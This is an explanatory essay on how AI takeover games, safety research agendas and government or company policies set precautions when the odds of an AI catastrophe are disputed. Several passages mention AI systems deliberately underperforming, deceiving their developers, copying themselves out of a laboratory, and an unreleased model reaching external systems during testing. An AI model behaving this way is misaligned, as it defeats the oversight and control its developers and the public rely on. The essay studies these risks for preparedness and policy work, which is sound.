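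Governments may fail to act on an exercise's findings even when they are clear. In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of a flu pandemic with about 950 participants. The official report concluded that the country's plans couldn't cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. By June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, officials had finished acting on only eight of the report's 22 recommendations. Cygnus simulated flu rather than a coronavirus, so following every recommendation wouldn't have been enough, but the exercise had found several weaknesses that turned out to matter, including in social care.

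Officials can't decide from an exercise alone which failures are worth repairing. Suppose a register of vulnerable machines would cost $20 million and reduce the damage from a $100 billion cyberattack by 1%, or $1 billion. The register would be worth its cost only if the chance of such an attack were above 2%. After an exercise, officials may have a better idea of whether the register would save $1 billion, but they need some other basis for judging how likely the attack is.

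### Why a repeated outcome is not a frequency

How often AIs take over in a game depends on rules the designers chose, so 30 takeovers in 40 games wouldn't mean that the chance of a real takeover is 75%. If the dice in a game like Adler's give the AI bad values half the time, about 500 AIs in a thousand games will have bad values, whatever the probability is for real AIs. Playing more games gives a more precise estimate of what happens under the rules, but it doesn't make the rules a more accurate description of the world.

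Changing the assumptions of a game can reverse its result. In one AI Futures game, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the designers expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had the competent and worried government, but it had too few advanced chips and too little influence to get an agreement, and the AIs won easily. The comparison helps explain why American support might be crucial to a pause, but one win for each side doesn't mean that humanity has a 50% chance of survival.

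Umpires affect results too. In 2002 the American military held a war game called Millennium Challenge, in which the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the forces of an imaginary enemy in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, and sank 16 American warships with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the fleet, restricted what he could do, and continued until the Americans won. A count of official results would include this as an American win and miss the exercise's most valuable finding, which was how Van Riper had sunk the fleet.

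Players may also act in ways that make the story they expect happen, and people who sign up for a game about an AI catastrophe expect a treacherous AI. In one game, the American AI had good values, but the other players didn't know this. When it kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming, they were horrified because they took it for an enemy. The person playing the AI explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

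The race in Intelligence Rising is also partly built in, because the game gives players rival companies and governments and puts transformative AI within their reach. The players' choices are more informative. Those running companies reassured governments while neglecting safety, though nobody required them to. If serving officials and executives often do this in games, that is some evidence that real companies might, although players don't answer to shareholders or risk prison or their careers. Many of the 43 games also shared facilitators and rules, so they are much weaker evidence than 43 independent observations would be.

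### Running an exercise without distorting the odds

Organisers could find out whether their exercises change participants' probability estimates by asking for them before the briefing and again after the exercise. They should ask about the chance of the event separately from the damage it would do. Suppose an official gives a rogue-AI cyberattack a 2% chance over the next five years and expects it to cause $50 billion of damage. During the exercise, she discovers that nobody can shut down the affected machines, and raises her damage estimate to $80 billion. Her expected loss rises from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, so she has good reason to take the scenario more seriously, even though she still gives it a 2% chance. If she raises that chance to 6% when nobody has presented evidence about how likely the attack is, she should suspect that the story influenced her estimate.

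A comparison group would make the test much better. Half the officials could play the cyberattack and half the virus, and everyone could estimate the chances of both before and after. If each group raised its estimate more for the crisis it played, the organisers would know that the exercise had caused the difference. A follow-up survey a month later would show whether the difference lasted.

Contrasting scenarios also help test the plan itself. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by GO-Science, the British government's science office, combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five futures for AI. It leaves British government policy out of all five so that officials can add their own and see how it performs. RAND could similarly write alternative second turns for Robot Insurgency, one in which the attacker really is China and another in which it is a criminal gang.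 In the first, a group that had rushed to cooperate with Beijing would discover the risk of that choice. The AI Futures Project likewise warns that the greatest danger of writing one scenario is becoming too attached to it, and recommends policies that would work in many others.

The published report of an exercise should describe what failed instead of giving odds. A minister can check a finding such as "In three of four sessions, nobody knew who could order the power company to disconnect", whereas "Players lost control in 75% of sessions" sounds like a forecast and doesn't identify anything to repair. The report should also list what the designers decided in advance, so that readers can separate the players' discoveries from the premise, and name the person responsible for each repair, with a date for testing it again.

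## How AI safety research divides its effort among scenarios

There are too few AI safety researchers to prepare for every way AI might go wrong, yet many work on scenarios they don't expect to happen. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, explained why in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Speaking for himself, Shah said he had seen no compelling argument that AI systems will by default turn against the people who build them. He thought the arguments showed only that this was plausible, but that this was enough to justify significant effort.

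### Why the likeliest world may not come first

Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance to a fast world, in which AI overtakes the best human scientists within three years, and an 80% chance to a slow world, in which that takes decades. A year of one person's work on precautions for the fast world would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points if that world is real. The same amount of work on precautions for the slow world would cut the risk by 0.01 points if that world is real. The researcher has to choose before knowing which world is real. The expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 points from preparing for the fast world and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 points from preparing for the slow one, so preparing for the fast world is better even though the slow one is four times as likely.

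The researcher's credence still matters. If the fast world had less than a one-in-six chance, preparing for the slow one would be better.

A year of work might achieve more in an unlikely scenario than in a likely one because the danger is greater, leaving more risk to remove. Fewer people may be working on the unlikely scenario, so nobody has taken on the most useful projects yet. There may also be less time, so researchers can't leave the work to a later, larger generation.

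The advantage of working on the fast world shrinks as more people work on it. Suppose that, in each world, an extra year of work is half as effective as the first once people have put in 100 years, and a third as effective after 200. The first 25 years of work should go to the fast world, and later work should be split between the two. Out of 250 years, 150 should go to the fast world and 100 to the slow one. A newcomer who found 100 years already spent on the fast world and none on the slow one should choose the slow one. Two researchers with identical credences can therefore reasonably work on different worlds if they start at different times.

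Shah applies this reasoning to his own career. He expects that AI able to speed up AI development will speed up technical safety research about as much, because the two kinds of work are so similar. He is less confident that governments will get the same help, or accept it. If he had to change jobs, one of his top two choices would be working out how to speed up governance.

### Anthropic's three cases

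Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts possible futures by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a big enough scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build such systems. Anthropic gives no odds for the three. It aims its research mostly at the intermediate case because it expects research to make the most difference there.

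Some arithmetic supports that choice. Suppose a research programme doubles the odds of a good outcome. A 50% chance of a good outcome then rises to 67%, while a 1% chance rises only to about 2% and a 99% chance only to 99.5%. Someone who gave the 50% case a 10% chance, and split the rest evenly between the other two, should still expect about 70% of the programme's benefit to come from the 50% case. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a similar reason in 2022 for having worked hardest when he thought humanity's chance of survival was roughly 50%.

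Safety research could still be useful in the pessimistic case, because if good researchers tried hard to make AI safe and couldn't, their results might persuade governments to stop AI development. Anthropic warns that a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. So it says people should act as though they may be in a pessimistic world until they have enough evidence that they aren't.

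Anthropic calls this a portfolio, but an investor's choice of shares doesn't usually affect how other companies perform, whereas research meant for one scenario can do harm in another. Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI models, partly because it believes that safety researchers need to study them. This is defensible in the intermediate case, but could bring disaster closer in the pessimistic case. Anthropic acknowledges the trade-off, but because it sells AI models, it also has a financial reason to doubt that we are in the pessimistic case, where nobody should build them.

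One of its researchers later put numbers on some of the dangers. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted in late 2025 from a document for Anthropic's staff, starts from the view that most current models are fairly well aligned. In early 2024 its author had given three estimates of what could go catastrophically wrong:

| Possible source of catastrophe | Estimate in early 2024 |
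|---|---|
| Learning to predict text makes a model hostile by itself | 5–10% |
| Further training brings out a hostile persona | 10–15% |
| Training on long tasks, such as running a business, produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% |

Nearly two years later, the author had lowered the estimate for text prediction to 1–5%. Training on long tasks remained the greatest worry, because companies had not yet done enough of it to reveal its effects. The essay recommends building models with this fault to study it before it arises by accident. In this case, the scenario the author considers most dangerous also gets priority in the research, although current models show little sign of it.

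Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is narrower than the three cases of 2023. It examines specific threats one at a time, starting with sabotage by an AI system, and considers both how one would expect a model to behave and how it behaved in tests.

### What Google DeepMind leaves for later

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, favour releasing most technologies in stages, watching for harm and then fixing it. They reject that method for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because waiting for the first one would be too dangerous. But precautions taken without much evidence may prove useless or counterproductive. They compromise by working now on risks from abilities they can foresee and deferring risks that would require more distant ones. For example, they defer the risk of an AI editing its own *weights* (the numbers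 it learns in training) and most of the new dangers that superintelligence might bring.

Putting off work on a risk is reasonable only if researchers can spot the risk before it arrives. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities won't make large jumps without a large increase in computing power or research effort, but they don't assume that progress will be slow. If AI speeds up its own development, a risk could go from remote to urgent within months, so safety research would have to speed up too.

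"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a paper from Google DeepMind, leaves out honest mistakes by AI systems. The laboratory expects severe harm from them to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already prevents most such accidents. The paper also leaves out harms for which no single person or system is at fault, such as those caused by competition, because preventing them often takes new norms or institutions, which one company can't easily create. A scenario's absence from a laboratory's research plan is therefore weak evidence of how likely the laboratory thinks it is.

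Someone also has to notice when a risk should no longer be deferred. In 2025, Shah and colleagues set aside "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it learns new ideas while working, partly because AI systems seemed far behind people at learning from a few examples. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That reason for waiting is now much weaker, although a model that is good at puzzles won't necessarily change its goals.

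The team had already changed some of its priorities by then. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of the team's overall vision. But the team used to favour conceptual work that might apply even to superintelligence, and avoided the everyday problems of Google's Gemini models because it thought they were poor guides to future dangers. It now works with the Gemini teams to align current models. Team members think today's models probably resemble the ones that will first speed up AI research. They also want to "cover worlds with short timelines", in which the next few Gemini models would do that research themselves, and they can want this without thinking such timelines likely.

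The team also shifted most of its effort away from *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler pieces. Its researchers had been using them to try to understand models, but the results on practical tasks were mostly negative. The team had learned that this way of detecting the danger was less promising, though the danger itself was no less likely than before.

### A funder with four worldviews

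Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety research and also funds work on global health and farm animals. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes how it divides money among four *worldviews*, each a set of beliefs about what matters and how to achieve it. The four worldviews respectively prioritize measurable gains in human wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and animals as well as people.

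The organisation presents the case against dividing the money fairly. An investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that one. Ordinary investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but a philanthropist who backs the wrong cause doesn't go bankrupt in the same way, and so can aim for the greatest expected benefit.

Coefficient Giving's main reply is that the worldviews disagree about what counts as a benefit. Comparing the number of chickens spared from cages with a small reduction in the risk of human extinction requires first deciding how much chickens matter, and more evidence may not settle that. Coefficient Giving therefore divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and says it has no precise formula. It accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard. It also expects diminishing returns within each worldview, and wants to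 be able to change direction if its views change.

Coefficient Giving pointed out in an earlier statement that the worldview most worth acting on may not be the one most likely to be correct. Similarly, the more likely of the fast and slow worlds may not be the one most worth preparing for. This choice is otherwise simpler, because preparing for either world is meant to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the benefits are on one scale. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to split the budget between the two worlds, but incomparable values are not.

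### Preparing for an early arrival

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, argued in a 2015 report that people may put too little work into scenarios where powerful AI comes soon, even if those scenarios are unlikely. Only people who start now can help make AI safe if it comes early, but many more will have had time to work on it if it comes late. Suppose researchers could put in 4,000 years of work before an early arrival and 50,000 before a late one, and doubling the total always does the same amount of good. An extra year of work would achieve 12.5 times as much in the early scenario, so it would be better to prepare for that scenario if its chance was above about 7%.

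In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn asked what such preparation would involve. He runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He thought AI might replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory by 2027, and that even people who expected this later should give the 2027 date at least a 10% chance and want a plan for it. He imagined a company that expected to build such AI by 2027 and would follow his advice, but would accept no more than three months' delay. He also assumed no breakthroughs in safety research and no major treaties.

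Hobbhahn concluded that an AI company must do at least two things. It must prevent its most capable model from being stolen or copying itself elsewhere. It must also make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't secretly working against the company, or can't succeed if it is. He therefore wanted companies to keep models reasoning in text that people can read, monitor that text closely, and develop safeguards that would work even if the text became unreadable. He compared the plan to adding brakes to a car before anyone has considered seat belts or airbags.

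In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues for slower projects. He wants governments and universities to prepare more for transformative AI arriving early, but thinks people who already work on AI safety may be planning as though it will. He gives a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, and his median estimate is 2038. A book that takes five years to have an impact therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Founding an organisation or a research field also takes years, but can have a much larger effect than a quick project. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI's possible arrival.

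Ord once worried that AI was too close for him to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but he has since met many people who say the book led them to work on such risks. This is only one success, and it came about in a world where AI did not arrive first. He was also writing before forecasters reported evidence of faster progress in autumn 2026. Someone who now gives a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years should halve the value of a five-year project. The project would then have to be more than twice as good as a quick one to be worth choosing, and some projects are.

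One reader of Ord's essay argued that work aimed at an early arrival of AI usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This strengthens the case for starting with the early scenario. Another reader argued that the sooner AI arrives, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment in time, so people who expect it soon should put more effort into delaying it. A short deadline makes researchers scarcer, but it can also make their research less effective. If AI is coming soon, a year spent winning support for a delay might reduce the risk more than a year of research would, or less if governments won't listen.

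Unfinished research may be useful too. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand an incomplete research agenda to the first AI systems able to continue it. The agenda would then affect what those systems work on, even if the people who wrote it had no time to finish. This assumes that the systems are trustworthy enough to do the work and that someone will give them the time and computing power.

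The essay *Enough about AI timelines* recommends choosing work that makes sense whenever AI arrives, much as robust decision making would. Its example is campaigning for a pause in AI development. The demand may be the same on any timeline, but a campaign that needs ten years to change the law would fail if AI arrived sooner.

### Assuming a convenient world

Yudkowsky objects to how people use this kind of reasoning in practice. Someone learns an unwelcome fact about AI, decides that humanity is doomed if it is true, and plans as though it were false. After doing the same with several more unwelcome facts, they are planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. He says a person could justify staking everything on an improbable assumption at most once, and that people who do it rarely keep count of how many such assumptions they have made.

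The researcher preparing for the fast world could easily make this mistake. The plan's expected benefit of 0.010 points already accounts for the 80% chance that the world is slow. Suppose the plan also works only if AI companies cooperate, which has a 50% chance, and only if models keep reasoning in readable text, which has a 50% chance if the companies cooperate. The expected benefit is then 0.0025 points, less than a third of the benefit of preparing for the slow world. A researcher who said "we're doomed otherwise, so let's assume it" about both conditions would still estimate 0.010 points, or 0.05 if they assumed the fast world too.

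Yudkowsky also thinks desperate plans tend to do harm, because people who believe everything depends on a plan will dismiss objections to it. Such plans take money and talent away from people who are realistic about the situation and could make use of unexpected good news. He would rather people improve humanity's chances in the world they actually believe they are in, however poor those chances are.

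*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* responds to the gloomy spirit of this advice more than to its logic. In card games, an "out" is a card that would rescue a losing hand. A player who can win only by drawing the queen of spades should play as though it will come, while remembering that it probably won't. The essay agrees that people must keep the real odds in mind, but argues that hope helps them keep working and doesn't require pretending the odds are better than they are. The analogy is limited because AI researchers can't calculate their odds the way a card player can.

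Researchers can also protect themselves by writing down their assumptions and what happens if those are wrong. Shah and colleagues do this for their assumption that AI will keep developing along its current path. If progress stalls, much of their research will matter less, but so will the danger. If a different kind of AI replaces today's, they will have to rethink much of their approach. Similarly, Shah and Farquhar rely heavily on reading models' reasoning, but are also preparing for a time when nobody can read it.

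Hobbhahn mostly avoids optimistic assumptions and plans for a world without a treaty or a scientific breakthrough. Too many pessimistic assumptions make a scenario improbable, just as too many optimistic ones do, but they are the less serious mistake. Precautions that work without a treaty or a breakthrough will usually still help if one comes along, while a plan that needs both will fail if either is missing. The main drawback of Hobbhahn's approach is that it could lead people to neglect the treaty. His plan still makes some optimistic assumptions, including that the company's leaders can be trusted to use their first powerful AI for safety research. He also admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might refuse to make sacrifices to keep its AI's reasoning readable.

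### Whether popular topics come to seem likely

The number of researchers working on a scenario can make it seem likely, just as publicity can. A newcomer who finds hundreds of papers about deceptive AI may take their number as evidence that AI will be deceptive, but researchers may have chosen the topic because it was neglected or because funders were paying for it. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Expert Survey* that funders and new researchers may follow the best-known laboratories and the dominant ideas, and so crowd out work that would achieve more.

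In one survey, 53 of the 515 researchers invited rated 105 areas of technical research. Each area got a score from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning how far solving its problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and another for how much progress an extra $10 million could buy in two years. An area's overall score was the product of its two averages, with a maximum of 25. The top area, with 21.25, was the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, and six of the top ten involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Eight areas, including several kinds of computer security, scored highly on importance but seemed too big for $10 million to buy much progress.

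The survey can't show whether popular topics are overrated. The organisers encouraged people to rate only areas they knew well, so most scores came from people who had probably chosen to work in the area they rated. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong sign that good opportunities exist, but people who thought well of their own work would have answered the same way. The top area's score is based on only three ratings of its importance and four of its tractability.

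Field asked people in different jobs how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while the averages for academics and engineers were between 3.2 and 3.6. The gap is large, but all the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so there may have been only seven of them. The gap also doesn't show that safety work made them worried, since worried people are more likely to choose that work.

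Support for safety research extends beyond the people who do it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and found that 70% thought the field should give safety research more priority than it did, a slightly larger share than in 2022. Some of them may have had everyday problems in mind, since the survey's definition of safety research included work on bias.

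Shah offers some evidence that researchers are influenced by more than their colleagues' opinions. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about what had changed their minds on AI safety, and he recalls that, with perhaps one exception, they named some improvement in AI's abilities, such as GPT-4. Those answers may be accurate, but people who changed their minds because their colleagues had would be unlikely to say so.

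To separate the explanations, someone would have to follow the same people over several years. Researchers could state their credence in a scenario when they apply for a job working on it, and again a year later. If those who got the job became more worried and similar applicants who ended up elsewhere did not, the job probably caused the change, either because they had studied the evidence or because their colleagues agreed with them.

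## How governments and AI companies set precautions without agreed odds

Researchers who disagree about the future can work on different scenarios, but a government has to pass one law for everyone, and a company has to either release a model or hold it back. Neither can wait until people agree on the odds of a catastrophe, so officials and engineers have found several ways to decide without that agreement. Some methods still need a rough probability, while others replace it with something easier to measure or only specify who must produce the evidence.

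### Scoring disasters on a grid

A *risk register* is a list of possible disasters, each scored for likelihood and harm. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers 89 risks, from terrorist attacks to plant pests, and is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. Officials plan for this scenario but don't predict that it will happen. Using a worst case for every risk stops them from comparing the best case of one disaster with the worst case of another, according to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

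Officials estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two years if it would be caused deliberately. They also score its harm on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine these into one impact score.

| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
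| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The government then places most of the risks on a grid, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. A hospital planner can see at a glance which disasters it considers both likely and severe. But the outermost bands are so wide that very different risks share a square. On the scale for deaths, human extinction scores the same as an accident that kills 1,001 people. A disaster with a 0.19% chance of killing a million people would share a square with one that has a 0.01% chance of killing 2,000, although the expected deaths are 1,900 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

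Because the grid uses two time periods, risks that are equally likely in any single year can get different scores. A cyberattack with a 4% chance of happening within two years scores 3 for likelihood. A storm with the same yearly odds would have an almost 10% chance of happening within five years, so it would score 4. The grid also doesn't show how easy each risk is to address, so a planner who always spent money on the risks nearest the top right corner could neglect a less likely disaster that was much easier to prevent.

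The phrase "highly unlikely" is also ambiguous. Officials leave out "highly unlikely" variations when they write a worst case, but in their standard vocabulary for likelihood it means a 5% to 25% chance. Most of the scenarios on the grid are less likely than that.

AI does not have its own position on the grid. The UK government treats it as a *chronic* risk, one that causes damage gradually, and its *Chronic risks analysis* assesses 26 such risks separately. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the government kept all risks under review and had already listed AI as a chronic one. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) still classes AI as chronic, though officials must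 now explain how it and other chronic risks could make sudden disasters worse.

That is a sensible way to treat misinformation or a slow loss of competitiveness. But the government defines the *acute* risks that belong on the grid as sudden events that need an emergency response. An AI that escaped and spread across rented computers within a week would fit that definition.

Another obstacle is that the classified assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times that minimum. But the forecasters thought most of the danger was decades away, so the two-year limit would still exclude it.

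### What the law counts as a risk

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) quotes almost the same definition from an international guide to writing product safety standards. The Act doesn't specify how to combine the two, such as by multiplying them to get an expected value, and its main test for the most powerful models requires neither. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the danger. A regulator can check that figure without knowing the odds of harm, but it is a crude substitute for estimating risk because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

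California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include the model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Fifty deaths, or a loss of $1 billion (roughly £750 million), would score only 3, or "moderate", on the British register's scales.

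American judges have long decided what was foreseeable in negligence cases, so the word has some established meaning. But it could cover a 1% chance or a 0.01% chance, and two companies with very different estimates could both accept the definition, as Kent's colleagues accepted "a serious possibility". SB 53 partly avoids this problem by setting no limit of its own. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to do what they published.

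OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California and EU laws. It uses "systemic" for California's catastrophic risks as well as the EU's systemic risks, so the company can follow one process even though the two laws define these risks differently.

### Commitments that wait for a capability

People who disagree about when a dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. On this basis, Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes that a company or government commit to having certain safeguards in place if a model gains a particular ability, and to delaying the model if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help.

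An example shows why this appeals to both sides. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected damage once such a model exists. One official thinks there is a 5% chance that the model will exist by 2028, and another thinks the chance is 80%. If they had to pay now, the first would expect a benefit of $50 million and refuse, while the second would expect $800 million and accept. But both should accept a commitment to pay only if the model arrives. The first would then expect to spend $10 million for a benefit of $50 million, and the second $160 million for $800 million.

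Governments and AI companies still have to agree that the ability is dangerous and that the safeguard would work. They must also be able to install the safeguard in time. If it takes two years to build, someone has to start paying for it before the model arrives, which reopens the dispute about when that will be.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, follows this pattern. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. They judge what counts as sufficient, which involves an opinion about acceptable odds.

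OpenAI's experience has since shown two weaknesses of waiting for a test result. In December 2025 it began planning as though new models could pose a high risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), which makes sense if safeguards take longer to prepare than a test takes to run. In August 2026, an unreleased model reached external systems during the company's own cybersecurity testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training and began rewriting its safety rules. An if-then commitment would require such a pause, but it came after the model had already got further than its safeguards were meant to allow.

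Touzet and colleagues call capability scores an input to an estimate of risk, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and what defences they meet. Whoever sets a capability threshold has to judge where the danger becomes unacceptable. People therefore still have to argue about odds, but only the odds that a model with a given ability will cause harm. They may find those easier to discuss than the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

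In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) objects that companies have planned mainly for their own models and for one type of hazard at a time. Their policies have no clear trigger for a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Companies also don't know what their rivals would do. In experimental games about climate change, players contribute far less to preventing a disaster when they don't know how much is needed to prevent it. AI companies may likewise do less to prevent a disaster when they are unsure where the danger lies.

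Competition has already weakened some promises. Mengesha and colleagues point out that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, any slowdown depends on whether its rivals take verifiable measures. That condition is understandable if stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful developer. But if every company waits for the others, they may all continue past a threshold they had all accepted.

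Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for the same set of scenarios. Each would state what would trigger a response, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Some might also deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act. The filings would at least reveal any cases where two agencies each expected the other to take charge. The deposits would be harder to run, because someone would have to decide whether a trigger had been met when a company denied it.

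### Having to show that a model is safe

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators to write one for every offshore installation. OpenAI introduced safety cases for its most capable models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

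An ordinary if-then commitment lets a company go ahead unless tests show that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires evidence that the model is safe. When there is little evidence either way, the company can therefore go ahead under the commitment but not under a safety case requirement. In Lohn's example of an expert with almost no evidence, the expert's Belief in a catastrophe was 0.001, so there was almost no evidence to trigger a safeguard. The catastrophe's Plausibility was 0.997, so there was almost no evidence to put in a safety case either.

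This makes safety cases the more cautious method, but also easier to satisfy on paper, because a company can argue convincingly against every danger it has listed and still overlook the most important one. Touzet and colleagues stress that safety cases aren't meant to map every route to harm or estimate how likely and severe each would be. They want developers to do that work first and use the results in the safety case.

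They also found that industries such as nuclear power and aviation combine two kinds of requirement. An airliner must be able to keep flying after losing an engine, however rarely engines fail, and its designers must also show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is extremely small. The first kind doesn't require agreed odds, but it is hard to apply to current AI because engineers can't examine a model's design and prove that it will never do something. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on provably safe AI systems. In the meantime, they suggest that regulators could compare developers' risk estimates with limits set in advance, which would again require trustworthy probabilities.

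The person who approves an AI model may not understand its safety case, the argument that it is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but a company in a hurry can now have an AI produce a coherent document that nobody fully understands. The paper proposes that decision-makers also state what they don't understand and show that they can explain the argument, predict how the system would behave and say what would change their minds. The researchers applied this proposal to an imaginary robot manufacturer but have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. They also note that AI developers don't give customers safety cases for their models, so a real manufacturer would have to build its own.

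### Planning for responses instead of causes

A government may face an AI disaster whatever companies promise, but it can prepare without deciding which kind is most likely. For years the British risk register based its pandemic scenario on a flu-like illness, and Mengesha and colleagues blame this for plans that didn't allow for people spreading Covid-19 before they felt ill. The UK government has since started using more varied scenarios. It also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power.

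*Capability-based planning* is a systematic way to set precautions without agreed odds. Planners list many scenarios, identify what a government would need to be able to do in each, and prioritize the abilities that would help across the list. American and British officials already use this method for other emergencies, and Mengesha and colleagues have adapted it for AI.

They begin with four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they pick three features with two options each, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for scenarios that cover the eight combinations. They choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and when several fit, they take the more severe ones.

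Next they list 65 things a government might do, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, a rater asks whether the action would meet a need, whether a competent government could do it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. If the action is relevant, the rater also scores how much it would help and how much it might harm others. A government can then choose actions by whatever rule it prefers. It might want those that help in as many of the 28 scenarios as possible without doing serious harm, or only those with no substitute in the worst scenarios.

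The team has rated only 13 of the 65 actions so far, with at most two ratings each, so its results are only illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that holds up, governments could start on both without settling how likely each crisis is or how cautious to be. A first step that needs few resources would be to name the agency that leads in each kind of crisis, since players in tabletop exercises repeatedly found that this hadn't been decided.

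The rankings change under a stricter rule that counts only actions able to alter the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 actions were needed and had no substitute. A government could therefore improve its coordination, feel better prepared and still fail because it lacked the legal power to make a cloud company switch off its machines.

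Priorities set without probabilities still depend on which scenarios the planners choose. When American officials drew up a list of capabilities in the 2000s, 12 of their 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this dependence by declaring in advance which features they will vary, though another team might choose different ones. They also acknowledge that their method can rank actions but can't determine how much to spend on each. To decide that, a treasury would need to know what each action costs and at least roughly how likely it is to be needed.

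### Policies that help even if the risk is small

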